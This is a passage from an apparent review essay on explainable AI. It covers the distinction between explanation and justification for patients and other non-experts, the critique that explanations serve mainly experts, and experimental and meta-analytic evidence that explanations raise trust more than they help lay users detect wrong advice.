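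They argue more firmly that a readable system is not enough. They imagine a simple algorithm for allocating kidneys that weighs all the right factors but also marks patients down for driving a red sports car. Anyone could understand this rule, and anyone who did would have reason to object to it.

### Three senses of justification

Tom wants to know whether his place in the queue is fair. The statin patient wants to know whether the estimate is right and whether the drug suits her. An answer to any of these questions can be called a "justification", and *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2024) separates three senses of the word.

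| Sense | What it requires | In the statin case |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Good grounds for believing the output | Among people with an estimate of 12%, about 12 in 100 did have a heart attack or stroke |
| Ethical | A decision that is fair, permissible or good for the person | The drug's benefits to her outweigh its burdens |
| Interpersonal | Reasons that this person can obtain and assess | Someone shows her how the benefits and burdens relate to what she cares about |

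Muralidharan and colleagues call the ethical sense "normative" and use the term broadly to include whether a treatment fits a patient's values. They assume that an AI system can be reliable about the facts and focus on the ethical and interpersonal senses. Babic and colleagues mean the ethical sense, as the kidney queue suggests.

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) combines the epistemic and ethical senses. On its account, a medical justification rests on sound research and on values the patient endorses. It cites aspirin and statins as treatments that doctors used because trials had shown they helped, even though doctors didn't understand how. Aspirin is the better example, since researchers developed statins to block an enzyme the body uses to make cholesterol.

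A decision can be justified in one sense but not in another. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a doctor who says, "Trust me, I have known you for the past thirty years", and recommends a treatment without discussing it. He is right about what suits the patient, and she has good grounds to believe him. The recommendation is justified in the epistemic and ethical senses, but Muralidharan and colleagues still object that he made a decision that was hers to make. An interpersonal justification would show her how the treatment relates to her own priorities. It need not tell her new facts, because she may know what she values without having seen that it favours one treatment over another.

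### When an explanation shows only a proxy

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can leave out what makes a decision correct. Selecting someone for an extra-care programme is correct if they need the care, and prescribing a drug is correct if it will do more good than harm. A model often has no direct measure of need or benefit, so it relies on proxies, which are measurable things that tend to go with them. A faithful explanation of the model's decision then describes those proxies.

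*Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes an algorithm that scored patients for programmes of this kind, using past medical spending as a proxy for need. Black patients used health services less than white patients, even when they had insurance, so the algorithm underestimated how much care they needed. An accurate explanation of a Black patient's low score could have been that her past treatment had cost little. To see the mistake, she would have had to know that low spending can mean a sick person is going without care. A justification would have had to claim that she needed less care than the patients ranked above her, and her doctor could have checked that claim against her medical record.

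Whether spending is a bad proxy also depends on the purpose of the programme. Past use might be a reasonable guide if places should go to the people most likely to use the services, but not if they should go to the sickest. A description of the algorithm can't establish which purpose is right.

A suspicious proxy can also lead to good advice. Suppose the statin system raised the patient's estimate because of her postcode. She might reject the advice as absurd, although the postcode could be standing in for air pollution or other local hazards that were not among the system's inputs. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that many bad chains of reasoning can lead to the right decision. On their view, a decision is justifiable to a patient if there is a good chain of reasoning that she can follow, even if the algorithm used a different one.

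The proxy argument shows that an explanation isn't enough, but an explanation is still useful. Only someone who knows that the algorithm used spending can say why it ranked Black patients too low, or how to fix it. That information is most useful to people who study the whole system, and much less useful to a patient who sees one score.

### What a patient can judge for herself

Muralidharan and colleagues think justification suits people without medical training because doctor and patient can divide the judgement between them. The doctor checks that the recommendation fits the medical evidence, and the patient judges whether it fits her values and priorities. She can trust the doctor about what the treatment will do and still decide whether she wants it.

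To illustrate this with invented figures, suppose the statin would cut the patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from 12% to 9%. Of 100 women like her who took it, 88 would have avoided a heart attack or stroke anyway, 9 would have one despite the drug, and 3 would avoid one because of it. Doctors would therefore have to treat about 33 such women for ten years for one to benefit. Suppose also that the drug causes muscle aches in 5 of every 100 women.

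The patient can't check these figures, but she can decide how much they matter to her, and the same evidence can reasonably lead to different choices. If she nursed her father after his stroke, she may gladly take about 3,650 tablets for a 1 in 33 chance of avoiding a stroke herself. If she already takes several medicines and has a job that keeps her on her feet, she may prefer to accept the risk of a stroke.

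Muralidharan and colleagues give a more serious example. Alice has advanced cancer and months to live, and she hopes to see the birth of her granddaughter in six months. An algorithm recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort, over chemotherapy. Her doctor can tell her that the algorithm maximises quality-adjusted life years, a measure of both the length and quality of life, but not why it reached that result for her. Chemotherapy might cause her severe suffering, or it might not keep her alive long enough to see the baby. Alice might accept the advice for either reason, but she can't tell whether either applies.

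In a second version of the story, an imagined "Justifiable AI" adds the reason that chemotherapy would give Alice only six more months and moderately reduce her quality of life. Her doctor confirms that this is medically plausible. Alice answers that six months is exactly what she wants and that she can bear the discomfort, so she chooses chemotherapy. The justification helped her by revealing a value judgement she didn't share, which gave her grounds to reject the recommendation.

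This division of judgement works only if someone competent judges the facts. A woman who asks a chatbot about statins at home may have no doctor to check the reply. If the drug actually lowered her risk only from 12% to 11.5%, doctors would have to treat 200 women for one to benefit, and she would have weighed her priorities against the wrong number. The wording can also influence her. "Cuts your risk by a quarter" and "helps 3 women in 100" describe the same fall from 12% to 9%, but the first sounds more impressive.

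### The case for the system's own reasons

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) reach almost the opposite conclusion. They argue that people who act on a system's advice often need the system's own reasons to take responsibility for what they do, because a person is morally responsible for an act only if she is in a position to know what she is doing.

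Their example is Herbert, a human resources manager who uses a hiring system. April, a Black woman, applies for a management job. Herbert puts her among the top three candidates because of her experience, grades and languages, but the system leaves her out. He knows a watchdog has accredited the system and that such systems can still have hidden biases. The system may be discriminating against April, or it may have detected a pattern he missed, for example that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he decides is arbitrary. If he follows the system and it is biased, he knows he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her.

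Baum and colleagues ask for a system's motivating reasons, by which they mean the information that played a part in producing its output. They don't claim that the system is aware of this information. Normative reasons determine whether rejecting April is right, but Baum and colleagues ask for motivating reasons because systems make mistakes, and a list of good reasons for rejecting her would not reveal a mistake.

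Herbert could then trace the disagreement to its source. He and the system might have different facts, perhaps about April's work experience, or they might agree on the facts but treat them differently. Suppose they agree that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system ignores the Yale degree because of the bribe and also counts the bribe against April's character. Herbert, who in this version has few scruples, takes the bribe as a sign of useful family connections. A counterfactual explanation would show him that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe, but not whether the bribe cancelled a point in her favour, counted against her or did both.

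Baum and colleagues agree that in some cases Herbert should go with whichever of the two has been right more often. In others, the two records are equally good, or nobody can establish them because it is hard to find out whether a company hired the best applicant. Obtaining the system's reasons is a more serious difficulty. Baum and colleagues accept that a neural network may contain nothing that people would recognise as a reason, and they suggest approximating the network with a simpler model, much as LIME does. Their proposal is therefore open to the same doubts about whether such approximations are faithful.

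Both sides agree that normative reasons determine whether a decision is right. They disagree about whether someone can recognise a wrong decision without seeing what produced it. Herbert is well placed to use the system's reasons because he knows his job and has already ranked the candidates himself, whereas the statin patient has no estimate of her own to compare with the system's 12%.

If April's race lowered her ranking, the system wronged her, even if a fair process would also have left her out. A good argument for hiring the other three would not show whether this happened. Similarly, a promise that race never counts in the kidney queue does not show that this is true. Somebody has to test it, for instance by changing a patient's recorded race and other details linked to it and checking whether his place in the queue changes.

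### Whether they are two things or one

Some writers doubt that explanation and justification differ as much as this debate suggests. Rotolo and Sartor (2023), in *Argumentation and explanation in the law*, define the justification of a legal decision as a set of arguments meant to show that it is correct. They distinguish two ways of explaining a decision. A causal explanation identifies what caused it, such as the judges' politics or a bribe. A rational explanation reconstructs the legal reasons that make the decision appropriate in its supporters' eyes.

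For Rotolo and Sartor, justification and rational explanation differ in purpose. They illustrate this with *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that there is no constitutional right to abortion. The majority justified the decision with arguments about how to interpret the constitution and about the powers of the individual states. A legal scholar who thinks the decision is wrong can explain it by setting out the same arguments, but the scholar is reporting how supporters defend the decision, while the judges are defending it themselves. Rotolo and Sartor also use "explanation" as a general term for both.

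This is less of a challenge to Babic and colleagues than it first appears, because the explanations they criticise are attempts at the causal kind, which Rotolo and Sartor also keep apart from justification. Rotolo and Sartor add that describing how a decision-maker reached a conclusion is no substitute for justifying it, partly because much of the process is unconscious and partly because it may include wrong turnings. But their point about purpose is important for readers of AI advice, because a paragraph that begins "Guidelines recommend a statin at this level of risk because" could be a report of what the guideline writers think or an argument that the patient should agree with them, and the wording may not show which.

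*Explaining Reasons* goes further and treats justification as a kind of explanation, because it analyses a normative reason for an act as an explanation of why the act would be good in some way. On this view, the woman who hears that a statin would spare 3 women in 100 has received an explanation of why taking the drug would be good, but not of why the system recommended it. The disagreement over whether a justification is an explanation is then mostly about terminology.

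### Reasons that the recipient can accept

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, distinguish explanation from justification by what each is meant to achieve. An explanation reports how a system reached a decision, and it succeeds if the recipient understands. A justification gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable, and it succeeds if the recipient finds the decision legitimate, even when it goes against them. This interpersonal sense of justification draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people reach agreement by exchanging arguments, and on the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who held that an argument succeeds by winning its audience's reasoned agreement.

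In one loan example, a bank tells an applicant that her income is below the level needed to cover the repayments. That explains the refusal, but she may ask who chose the level and why. A justification would add that the bank sets this level using statistics and regulatory guidelines, so that people don't take on debts they can't afford. It would also say that applicants just below the level can ask for another product or a new assessment.

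Tajouri and colleagues describe four models of communication, drawn mainly from Habermas. Each can serve either purpose. The table applies them to a refused loan.

| Model | As an explanation | As a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A correct account of how the system calculated the risk | The calculation meets scientific and technical standards |
| Norm-oriented | The laws and policies that the designers built in | The refusal complies with a law or moral standard, whether or not the designers had it in mind |
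| Expressive | The values behind the designers' choices, such as avoiding bad debts | Values that the applicant shares, such as not borrowing more than she can repay |
| Communicative | A conversation that helps her understand the refusal | An exchange of arguments about whether the refusal is legitimate |

They expect technical justifications to work badly with lay people, who may not understand them and may dispute the decision anyway. An appeal to the law can also fail if the applicant thinks the law treats her unfairly. They favour the communicative model when the two sides have different interests, because the applicant can respond. She might say that she missed payments during a short illness, and the bank might then have to reconsider its rule or defend it.

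A recipient's acceptance of a justification is an uncertain test of whether the decision is right. She may accept a poor argument because it flatters her, or reject a sound one because she badly needs the loan she was refused. Tajouri and colleagues acknowledge that an institution can choose reasons because they are appealing. They imagine a company whose software rejects job applicants from outside a wealthy neighbourhood. The company says it hires nearby people to support the local economy, but its real motive may be to keep out poorer applicants or those from ethnic minorities. The stated reason is respectable, and an applicant would need to know whom the company hires, or how the software filters addresses, to tell that it was a pretext.

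## The argument that explanations presume an expert reader

Critics in law and medicine object that explainable AI mostly helps experts. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, argues that explanation methods are mainly for technical staff, and that technical details alone don't give a loan applicant knowledge she can act on. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends the field, but one of the seven common criticisms it lists is that explanation methods could be useful to trained professionals and dangerous for everyone else. The criticism has four premises when applied to non-expert users.

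1. An explanation helps someone decide whether to rely on advice only if she can judge what it says.
2. Judging it takes knowledge of the subject, of the explanation method, or of both.
3. Non-expert users lack this knowledge.
4. Explainable AI frameworks give them nothing else to judge by.

So the frameworks do not serve non-expert users.

"Serve" here means helping someone decide whether to rely on advice, although explanations have other uses. One reply to premise 1 is that a patient could follow a system with an excellent record without judging any explanation, but then the record helps her and the explanation adds nothing. A better reply is that she could show the explanation to a pharmacist, so the premise should allow for someone else to judge it.

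### What a doctor could notice in the statin figures

Suppose the system shows the 58-year-old woman a feature attribution that breaks her 12% risk into a baseline of 7%, plus 3.5 percentage points for age and 1.5 for blood pressure. A doctor might first notice that cholesterol has no figure, and would want to know why, and whether the system had asked about smoking and diabetes. To assess a patient's risk, doctors collect details from her medical history, vital signs and laboratory results and enter them into a risk calculator, as *Evaluating Cognitive Load in Clinical Workflows Highlights Leverage Points* describes.

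She could also judge whether the figures are plausible. If the patient's blood pressure was normal, a contribution of 1.5 points would be strange. *Learning to Predict with Supporting Evidence* (2021), a paper on predicting clinical risk, contains a similar case, in which a patient's heart rate contributed significantly to a prediction of high risk even though it was within the normal range of 60 to 100 beats per minute. A doctor who knows that range would see that something needs checking. She could check the total too, and if her own calculator gave 6%, she would doubt the system's 12% even if the attributions looked sensible.

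The patient sees the same two numbers. She may notice that there is no figure for the cholesterol result she entered, but she can't tell whether that is a fault or a sign that her cholesterol is ordinary. She doesn't know how much age usually adds at 58. An online calculator could give her a second estimate, but if it differed from the first, she couldn't tell which to trust.

Simpler language would not solve this problem. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a patient, Hal, for whom an AI system recommends palliative care over chemotherapy. A LIME explanation shows that the system gave a lot of weight to the fact that he likes to play badminton. Hal can understand that, but he can't tell whether badminton is a good proxy for something that affects his length or quality of life, or whether it reflects a bias in the training data.

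Medical knowledge isn't always enough either, because the reader has to know what the numbers are measured against. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024), the attributions for an invented 65-year-old smoker's cancer risk depend on the values chosen for a baseline patient. If the baseline patient in the statin case were also 58, age would get 0 points and blood pressure 2. A doctor who had never heard of baselines might conclude that the system didn't use age. *Learning to Predict with Supporting Evidence* acknowledges that clinicians who don't work in machine learning may struggle to interpret attributions.

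Expertise can also mislead. *Transparent AI* (2025) cites research in which domain experts trusted explanations that matched what they already knew, and warns that doctors may be trusting explanations for the wrong reasons. A doctor could accept a false explanation of a model because it makes medical sense. But she still has far more knowledge to check it against than the patient does.

### "Inmates running the asylum"

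Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argued in *Explainable AI* that the field was neglecting its intended users because most AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves. They took the phrase "inmates running the asylum" from the title of a book by Alan Cooper, who said that software is often hard to use because programmers control the design and design for themselves.

As evidence, Miller and colleagues examined a reading list of 23 articles that researchers had compiled for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. They considered 17 of the articles to be on topic, and 11 of those cited no social science research on explanation. Three of the 17 were reviews or position papers with nothing to test, and four of the other 14 had tested their explanations on people. The paper that introduced LIME was one of the four, so a method can be tested on people and still produce figures that a patient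 can't judge. Miller and colleagues called their survey "merely illustrative", and 14 papers are too few to describe a field.

Interviews with organisations that use explanations are better evidence of who receives them. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* draws on interviews with about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest discussed how organisations had used them. In five of the eight uses the paper summarises, the explanations went to machine learning engineers. In the other three, they went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None went to borrowers, policyholders or people whose posts a moderator might remove. The eight cases are a selection, and most of the organisations that described their use of explanations belonged to the same non-profit, the Partnership on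 AI, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

In the interviews, organisations also generally treated domain experts' judgement as the test of a good explanation. One company worked with financial institutions, whose risk analysts checked before launch that a credit model used the same features a person would. The explanations had the form "55% of the decision was decided by your age". An analyst could compare that with her experience of lending, which a customer would not have. The company hoped to show such explanations to customers eventually.

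Besides habit, there were technical obstacles. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced the price of their policies, but the calculation was too slow, and many of the customers it picked out were unusual drivers who influenced everybody's price.

More recent interviews in the news industry suggest that little has changed there. In *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers and product owners at nine news organisations about the systems that recommend articles. No organisation reported using explainability algorithms, though three had dashboards that helped editors see what the recommender was doing. One engineer recalled that only one person, a student, had got in touch to ask about the system in its first year. Readers may not care why a website recommends an article, so this is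 weak evidence about patients or borrowers.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) made the largest count of explainable AI papers that include tests on people, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database, searched the titles and abstracts for phrases that suggested tests on people, and read the 253 papers that matched. Of these, 128 had a human evaluation (0.7% of the original total), 109 had none, and 16 were off topic.

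The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search covered phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback" but not "user study", a common name for this kind of test. A paper that used only that name in its abstract would have counted as untested. Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true share were ten times their estimate, it would be only 7%.

Other counts are higher but still low. Suh and colleagues cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five had evaluated explanations with users. *Position* (2026) surveyed machine learning papers, using a language model to classify them, and found user studies in 11%. The survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common. By contrast, 56% of the papers claimed to have tested faithfulness (how well an explanation matches the model), which researchers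 can measure without showing the explanation to anyone.

Tests on people can also be poor. Some of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable, and 13 did not report the number of participants.

These counts are weaker evidence of a preference for experts than the interviews, because they show that developers seldom check whether anyone, expert or not, understands an explanation. When researchers do study how people rely on AI, they mostly recruit lay people. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 such studies and found that 20 used lay users or crowd workers, though in 45% of the studies the tasks were unrelated to the participants' expertise.

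### Explanations that need no special knowledge

The claim that judging an explanation takes special knowledge is too strong, because some mistakes are obvious to the person concerned. If the attribution lists smoking and the woman has never smoked, she knows the system has a false record of her, though her doctor might not. A loan applicant can similarly recognise a debt she has already repaid.

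One organisation in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* wanted to find errors in applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, and tell applicants how to correct them. It used counterfactual explanations. An applicant needs no medical or technical training to see that she has entered the wrong date of birth.

This objection is sound but limited. A plain list of the information the system used would reveal the same errors. The attribution adds only the size of each entry's effect, so the woman can see whether the false record of smoking accounted for five points of her risk or almost none. And although a wrong entry gives her a reason to doubt the advice, a correct record gives her little reason to accept it, because the system could have every fact about her right and still overestimate her risk.

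### Tailoring and teaching

Cinà and colleagues accept that no single explanation will suit everyone. They propose designing different explanations for different users and dealing with misunderstanding through sound methods, training and "expectation management". They note that many researchers misuse p-values, a standard measure in statistics, and argue that this is not a good reason to abandon significance tests.

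This reply works well for doctors. In Cinà and colleagues' example, a method singles out a patient's body mass index and glucose level, and a clinical user considers whether the output makes sense. A hospital can train that user, and European rules on medical devices already cover training. But a patient who asks about statins once in her life won't take a training course first. Cinà and colleagues also note that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because using a complex tool requires some knowledge of how it works. By that standard, patients should not interpret the explanations themselves.

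Teaching lay people is also a different task from explaining a model to scientists. In *The Relations Between Pedagogical and Scientific Explanations of Algorithms*, Pégny (2020) studied algorithms used by the French administration and argued that many questions from the public can be answered without describing an algorithm's inner workings. But for one case, a score for allocating donated hearts, he concluded that a lay explanation also has to explain the experts' terms and knowledge. The statin patient could likewise need some cardiology explained.

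Non-experts can also read too much into an explanation they seem to understand. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes research in which they mistook an explanation of one output for an explanation of the whole model, or inferred more from highlighted parts of an image than the highlights supported. It attributes these errors only partly to users' own thinking.

Developers write tailored explanations badly without help. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave 194 graduate students, most with data science experience, a model that grades eye scans for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The students wrote explanations of the model in general and of individual results. They chose the audience in the first experiment and wrote for nurses and patients in the second.

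The researchers judged that 88% of the solutions would be incomprehensible to people without machine learning expertise, and that 22% of the explanations for patients relied on unexplained medical terms. In the first experiment, 98% of the explanations of individual results marked parts of the scan, often with no guidance on how to interpret the marks. All the students were told to use plain language, but only four explanations of individual results passed a test for an eighth-grade reading level, roughly that of a 14-year-old. In the second experiment, grading students on following the rules made them follow more of them, but barely improved how well the explanations suited their readers.

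The students knew little about the disease, and their course had mostly taught them technical methods. A company could do better by hiring designers and consulting doctors. No nurses or patients rated the explanations, so the percentages reflect the researchers' opinion of what such readers would understand.

A few students did write well for patients. One told the patient that the scan showed a serious form of the disease, with abnormal blood vessels growing in the retina that could cause blindness, and that she should see an eye specialist urgently. This summary is clear because it tells the patient what the result means for her and what to do next. But it doesn't describe how the model graded the scan, so she still has to take the diagnosis on trust.

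Tailoring can therefore make an explanation understandable without giving the reader a way to judge it. "Your age raised your risk more than your blood pressure did" is clear, but the patient can't tell whether age raised the estimate by the right amount. Her question may also be about the treatment rather than the estimate. According to *From digital reminders to artificial intelligence–enabled understanding*, a doctor may find the case for a statin obvious from a patient's cholesterol, previous disease or estimated risk, while the patient may ask, "What will this treatment actually do for me?"

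### Whether the frameworks already grant the point

Defenders can reply that the critics are attacking a view nobody holds. NIST says that an explanation is meaningful only if its intended audience can understand it. *Explainable AI* (2024), which surveyed a panel about AI in health over several rounds, similarly concludes that different purposes require different explanations. It contrasts a developer improving a system with a patient learning about her treatment. Defenders can therefore argue that the framework is sound, and that a system that gives patients an explanation meant for radiologists fails to follow it.

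The reply is right that these documents require explanations people can understand, but the critics object that people can't judge those explanations. Hal understood that badminton had counted towards his recommendation, but that didn't help him decide. A developer could fully meet the requirement and still leave him unable to decide.

Frameworks designed to adapt to the user can also leave out lay people. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* criticises existing methods because their explanations often mean little to non-experts, and proposes explanations suited to each user's skill. But its three user groups are data scientists, data analysts and domain experts. Its "non-experts" are mainly people such as clinicians and energy traders, who know their subject but not AI. *Transparent AI* likewise describes end users as "clinicians, loan officers,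 or other domain experts", and says they "naturally assess explanation reasonableness", which may be true of a cardiologist but not of her patients.

The claim that frameworks give non-experts nothing else to judge by is false if taken literally, because EUCA's information about performance and NIST's principle of knowledge limits both give a patient some reason to believe an answer. Nahar and colleagues report that end users, when asked, tend not to want detailed technical explanations and would rather know that a model is involved, what data it uses and whether outsiders have audited it.

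People can also learn about a system by using it. In *Actionable AI* (Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025), 22 pairs of non-experts played a video game in which an AI system balances a pole on a moving cart. The players had to steer the cart past a series of gates, and nobody explained how the system worked. Within half an hour, 14 of the 22 pairs were playing well. But they could see at once when the pole fell and try again, whereas the woman considering a statin gets no such feedback.

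### Which users the argument covers

The argument is weakest for domain experts. Unlike non-experts, they know the subject, and training can teach them much of what they don't know about the explanation method. Cinà and colleagues' reply works for domain experts if they receive that training.

The argument is much stronger for non-expert users, though it needs two corrections. First, these users can sometimes find a reason to reject advice, such as a false entry about themselves, but they have no way to confirm that the advice is right. Second, the criticism applies to explanations of how a system reached its output, not to everything a framework recommends. With those corrections, the argument holds for the statin patient if she is on her own. If a doctor can judge the explanation for her, the explanation helps her indirectly.

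Decision subjects often have a different problem from people deciding whether to accept advice. An applicant refused a loan wants to know whether she can challenge the refusal. If the explanation shows that the lender counted a debt she has already repaid, that error may be enough, and she doesn't have to show that the lender's model is wrong in general.

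## Experiments on explanations given to non-experts

If non-experts can't judge what an explanation tells them, giving them one shouldn't make them better at telling right advice from wrong. In a typical experiment to test this, people make a series of decisions with advice from an AI system, some of it deliberately wrong. One group sees only the advice, and another also sees an explanation. If explanations help people judge the advice, the second group should reject more of the wrong advice while still accepting the right advice.

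Researchers measure the success of explanations in different ways. Some count how many correct decisions people make. Others look at whether people follow wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject right advice (under-reliance). Others test understanding, usually by asking people to predict what the system will do, or ask people how much they trust the system.

Explanations can make people's decisions more accurate without making them better at judging a system's advice. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed 69.9% of the correct advice without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. If the system were right 80% of the time, those rates would produce good decisions in about 64% of cases without explanations and 67% with them. The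 data give no sign that explanations made participants better at spotting mistakes. Participants agreed with the system more often, which improves accuracy when the system is usually right.

### Feeling informed

Questionnaires have a different weakness, which is that they rely on people's own view of how well they judge. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea about a system each of them had used. Those who trusted their system more also tended to feel that they could tell when to trust it. Rehman had no record of how often the systems were right, and warns that this feeling may not match how well people actually judge.

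An experiment with 200 people suggests that the difference can be large. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed participants a jagged line, like a chart of share prices, and asked whether a simulated AI would label it A or B. The label depended on whether the line had a peak (A) or a valley (B) at one particular place, but the rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size. A coloured overlay, made to look like a feature attribution, highlighted the stretch that had determined the label. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the labels of 20 more without it.

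When the overlay was in exactly the right place, participants predicted 69% of the labels correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the 51 people in this group, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 labels right, while many of the others did little better than guessing. Only 14 could say what pattern the AI was using. When the overlay covered only 70% of the right stretch, the average fell to 54%, and it was about the same at 55% overlap.

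People's impressions of their own understanding fell much less. In the group with perfect overlays, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the two worst overlays, 40% and 37% still agreed, although almost nobody in those groups could predict the labels well. Participants' ratings were somewhat related to their scores when the overlays were perfect, and hardly related otherwise. Real users can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, so they can't tell whether to trust their feeling of understanding.

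Baer and colleagues chose meaningless lines so that participants couldn't use prior knowledge. Their simulated AI never made a mistake, so the experiment tested whether people could follow the system, not whether they could notice when it was wrong.

Even people who understand an explanation may not use it in a way that would reveal an error. *CoAX* (2026) describes how 20 students without relevant training reasoned about a model that rated alcohol as high or low quality from five attributes, such as acidity. When they had feature attributions, they added up the numbers. Without them, they guessed how much each attribute mattered and added up their guesses. Adding up attributions is a sensible way to predict the model's answer, but it doesn't check whether that answer is correct.

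In *When more precision is worse* (2026), people judged AI systems from explanations that showed which recognisable parts of a scene a system had picked up. Participants did not mark a system down for using an irrelevant background in addition to the features that mattered, and they even seemed to reward using the background as a shortcut. One suggested reason is that they were applying habits from human conversation. Someone pointing out a difference between two things keeps everything else the same, so participants may have taken a constant background as a sign of a clear explanation when it was a sign of a faulty model, such as one that relies on the name of a hospital in a cancer scan.

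### Explanations without content

Researchers suspected that people might respond to the mere presence of an explanation. In 2019 Eiband and colleagues tested "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but give no information. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) report in *My, my, how can I resist you?* that these affected trust about as much as real explanations did. Baer and colleagues cite later experiments in which explanations made people more likely to follow an AI system whether or not it was right.

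Spillner and colleagues tested explanations that were informative but false. They asked 80 people to guess whether each of ten old songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants then saw the predictions of a supposed AI, half of which were wrong, and could change their answers. For one group, each prediction came with a one-paragraph explanation that ChatGPT had based on a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. One explanation praised the singer's "emotive delivery", although the AI had supposedly been given only the artist, the country and the lyrics.

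Participants who read these paragraphs followed the AI less than the others and were more critical of its performance, yet they reported trusting it more. This is a reason not to use reported trust to predict behaviour. It is weaker evidence about false explanations, because only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. The group with explanations had also done better and taken longer before seeing any explanations, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

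### Crowd workers and journalists

Few experiments give lay people and experts the same task. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, did so with 406 crowd workers and 27 journalists. Each person judged how truthful eight news items were, first alone and then with a rating from a simulated AI, which was wrong for two of the eight. One version gave only the rating, another also highlighted claims and emotional language in the article and scored its readability, and a third added a short written explanation to the rating.

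The AI alone was 75% accurate. Crowd workers scored 73% alone and 82% with the AI, while journalists scored 88% alone and 89% with the AI. The written explanations helped crowd workers most, and Schmitt and colleagues conclude that these explanations brought lay people close to expert level.

That conclusion depends on only eight to ten journalists per version. They were significantly more accurate than crowd workers when both groups saw highlights, and the difference was not significant when both saw written explanations. But it was also not significant when both saw only the rating, and with so few journalists, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

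People composed the written explanations using material from fact-checking websites such as Snopes, and could include facts that were not in the article. Schmitt and colleagues describe these texts as an idealised version of what a future system might produce. They were largely justifications, while the highlights were closer to ordinary explanations. The study offers some support for the critics of explainable AI, since the version that helped lay people most gave them information about the world.

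Schmitt and colleagues report that the written explanations in the same version also led to blind trust, especially among crowd workers. Both groups agreed with the AI less when its rating was wrong, but journalists resisted the wrong ratings much better. The main comparison on these two articles is between journalists and crowd workers, so it is hard to know how much of the blind trust came from the written explanations.

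Knowledge of AI also affects how people use explanations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a study in which 36 people with varied expertise used software that builds models automatically. Machine learning experts studied the steps the software had taken to build a model, while the others preferred a simplified version of the finished model. Only the machine learning experts gained a better understanding of how the system had learned.

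### What the pooled results show

Individual experiments have produced conflicting results, so the best evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies in which people chose between options and researchers could check the answers. Its main comparison covers 7,706 participants, who received AI advice either with or without an explanation.

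Adding an explanation to AI advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average, were 15 percentage points, the improvement would be about 1.4 points, or roughly one more correct decision in 75. The true effect may be smaller, because it was 0.05 in the studies with the soundest methods, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias. People who received AI advice with an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit appears to come from the advice.

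| Type of explanation | Gain over AI advice alone, in standard deviations | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | Yes |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | No |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | No |

The differences between the three types could be due to chance, so Haag does not recommend any of them over the others. The analysis did not separate lay people from experts. It also measured only accuracy, so an explanation that made people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, could count as an improvement.

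In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies to see whether people with AI advice did better than both the people alone and the AI alone. When participants received explanations but never found out whether their answers were right, people with AI advice did worse than the better of the two by 0.31 standard deviations. When they received both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30 standard deviations, though the range of plausible values included zero.

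Feedback might let people learn from explanations. Someone who sees that the system is usually wrong when it weights one factor heavily can start to distrust such answers. Berger and colleagues are cautious about this because only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none compared people who received it with people who didn't. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. If the pattern is real, the statin patient, who gets an explanation but no feedback, is in the situation that produced the worst results.

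Explanations seem to affect trust more than accuracy. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Higher trust is good if the system deserves it, but if explanations raise trust without improving people's ability to spot errors, they will leave users of a bad system worse off.

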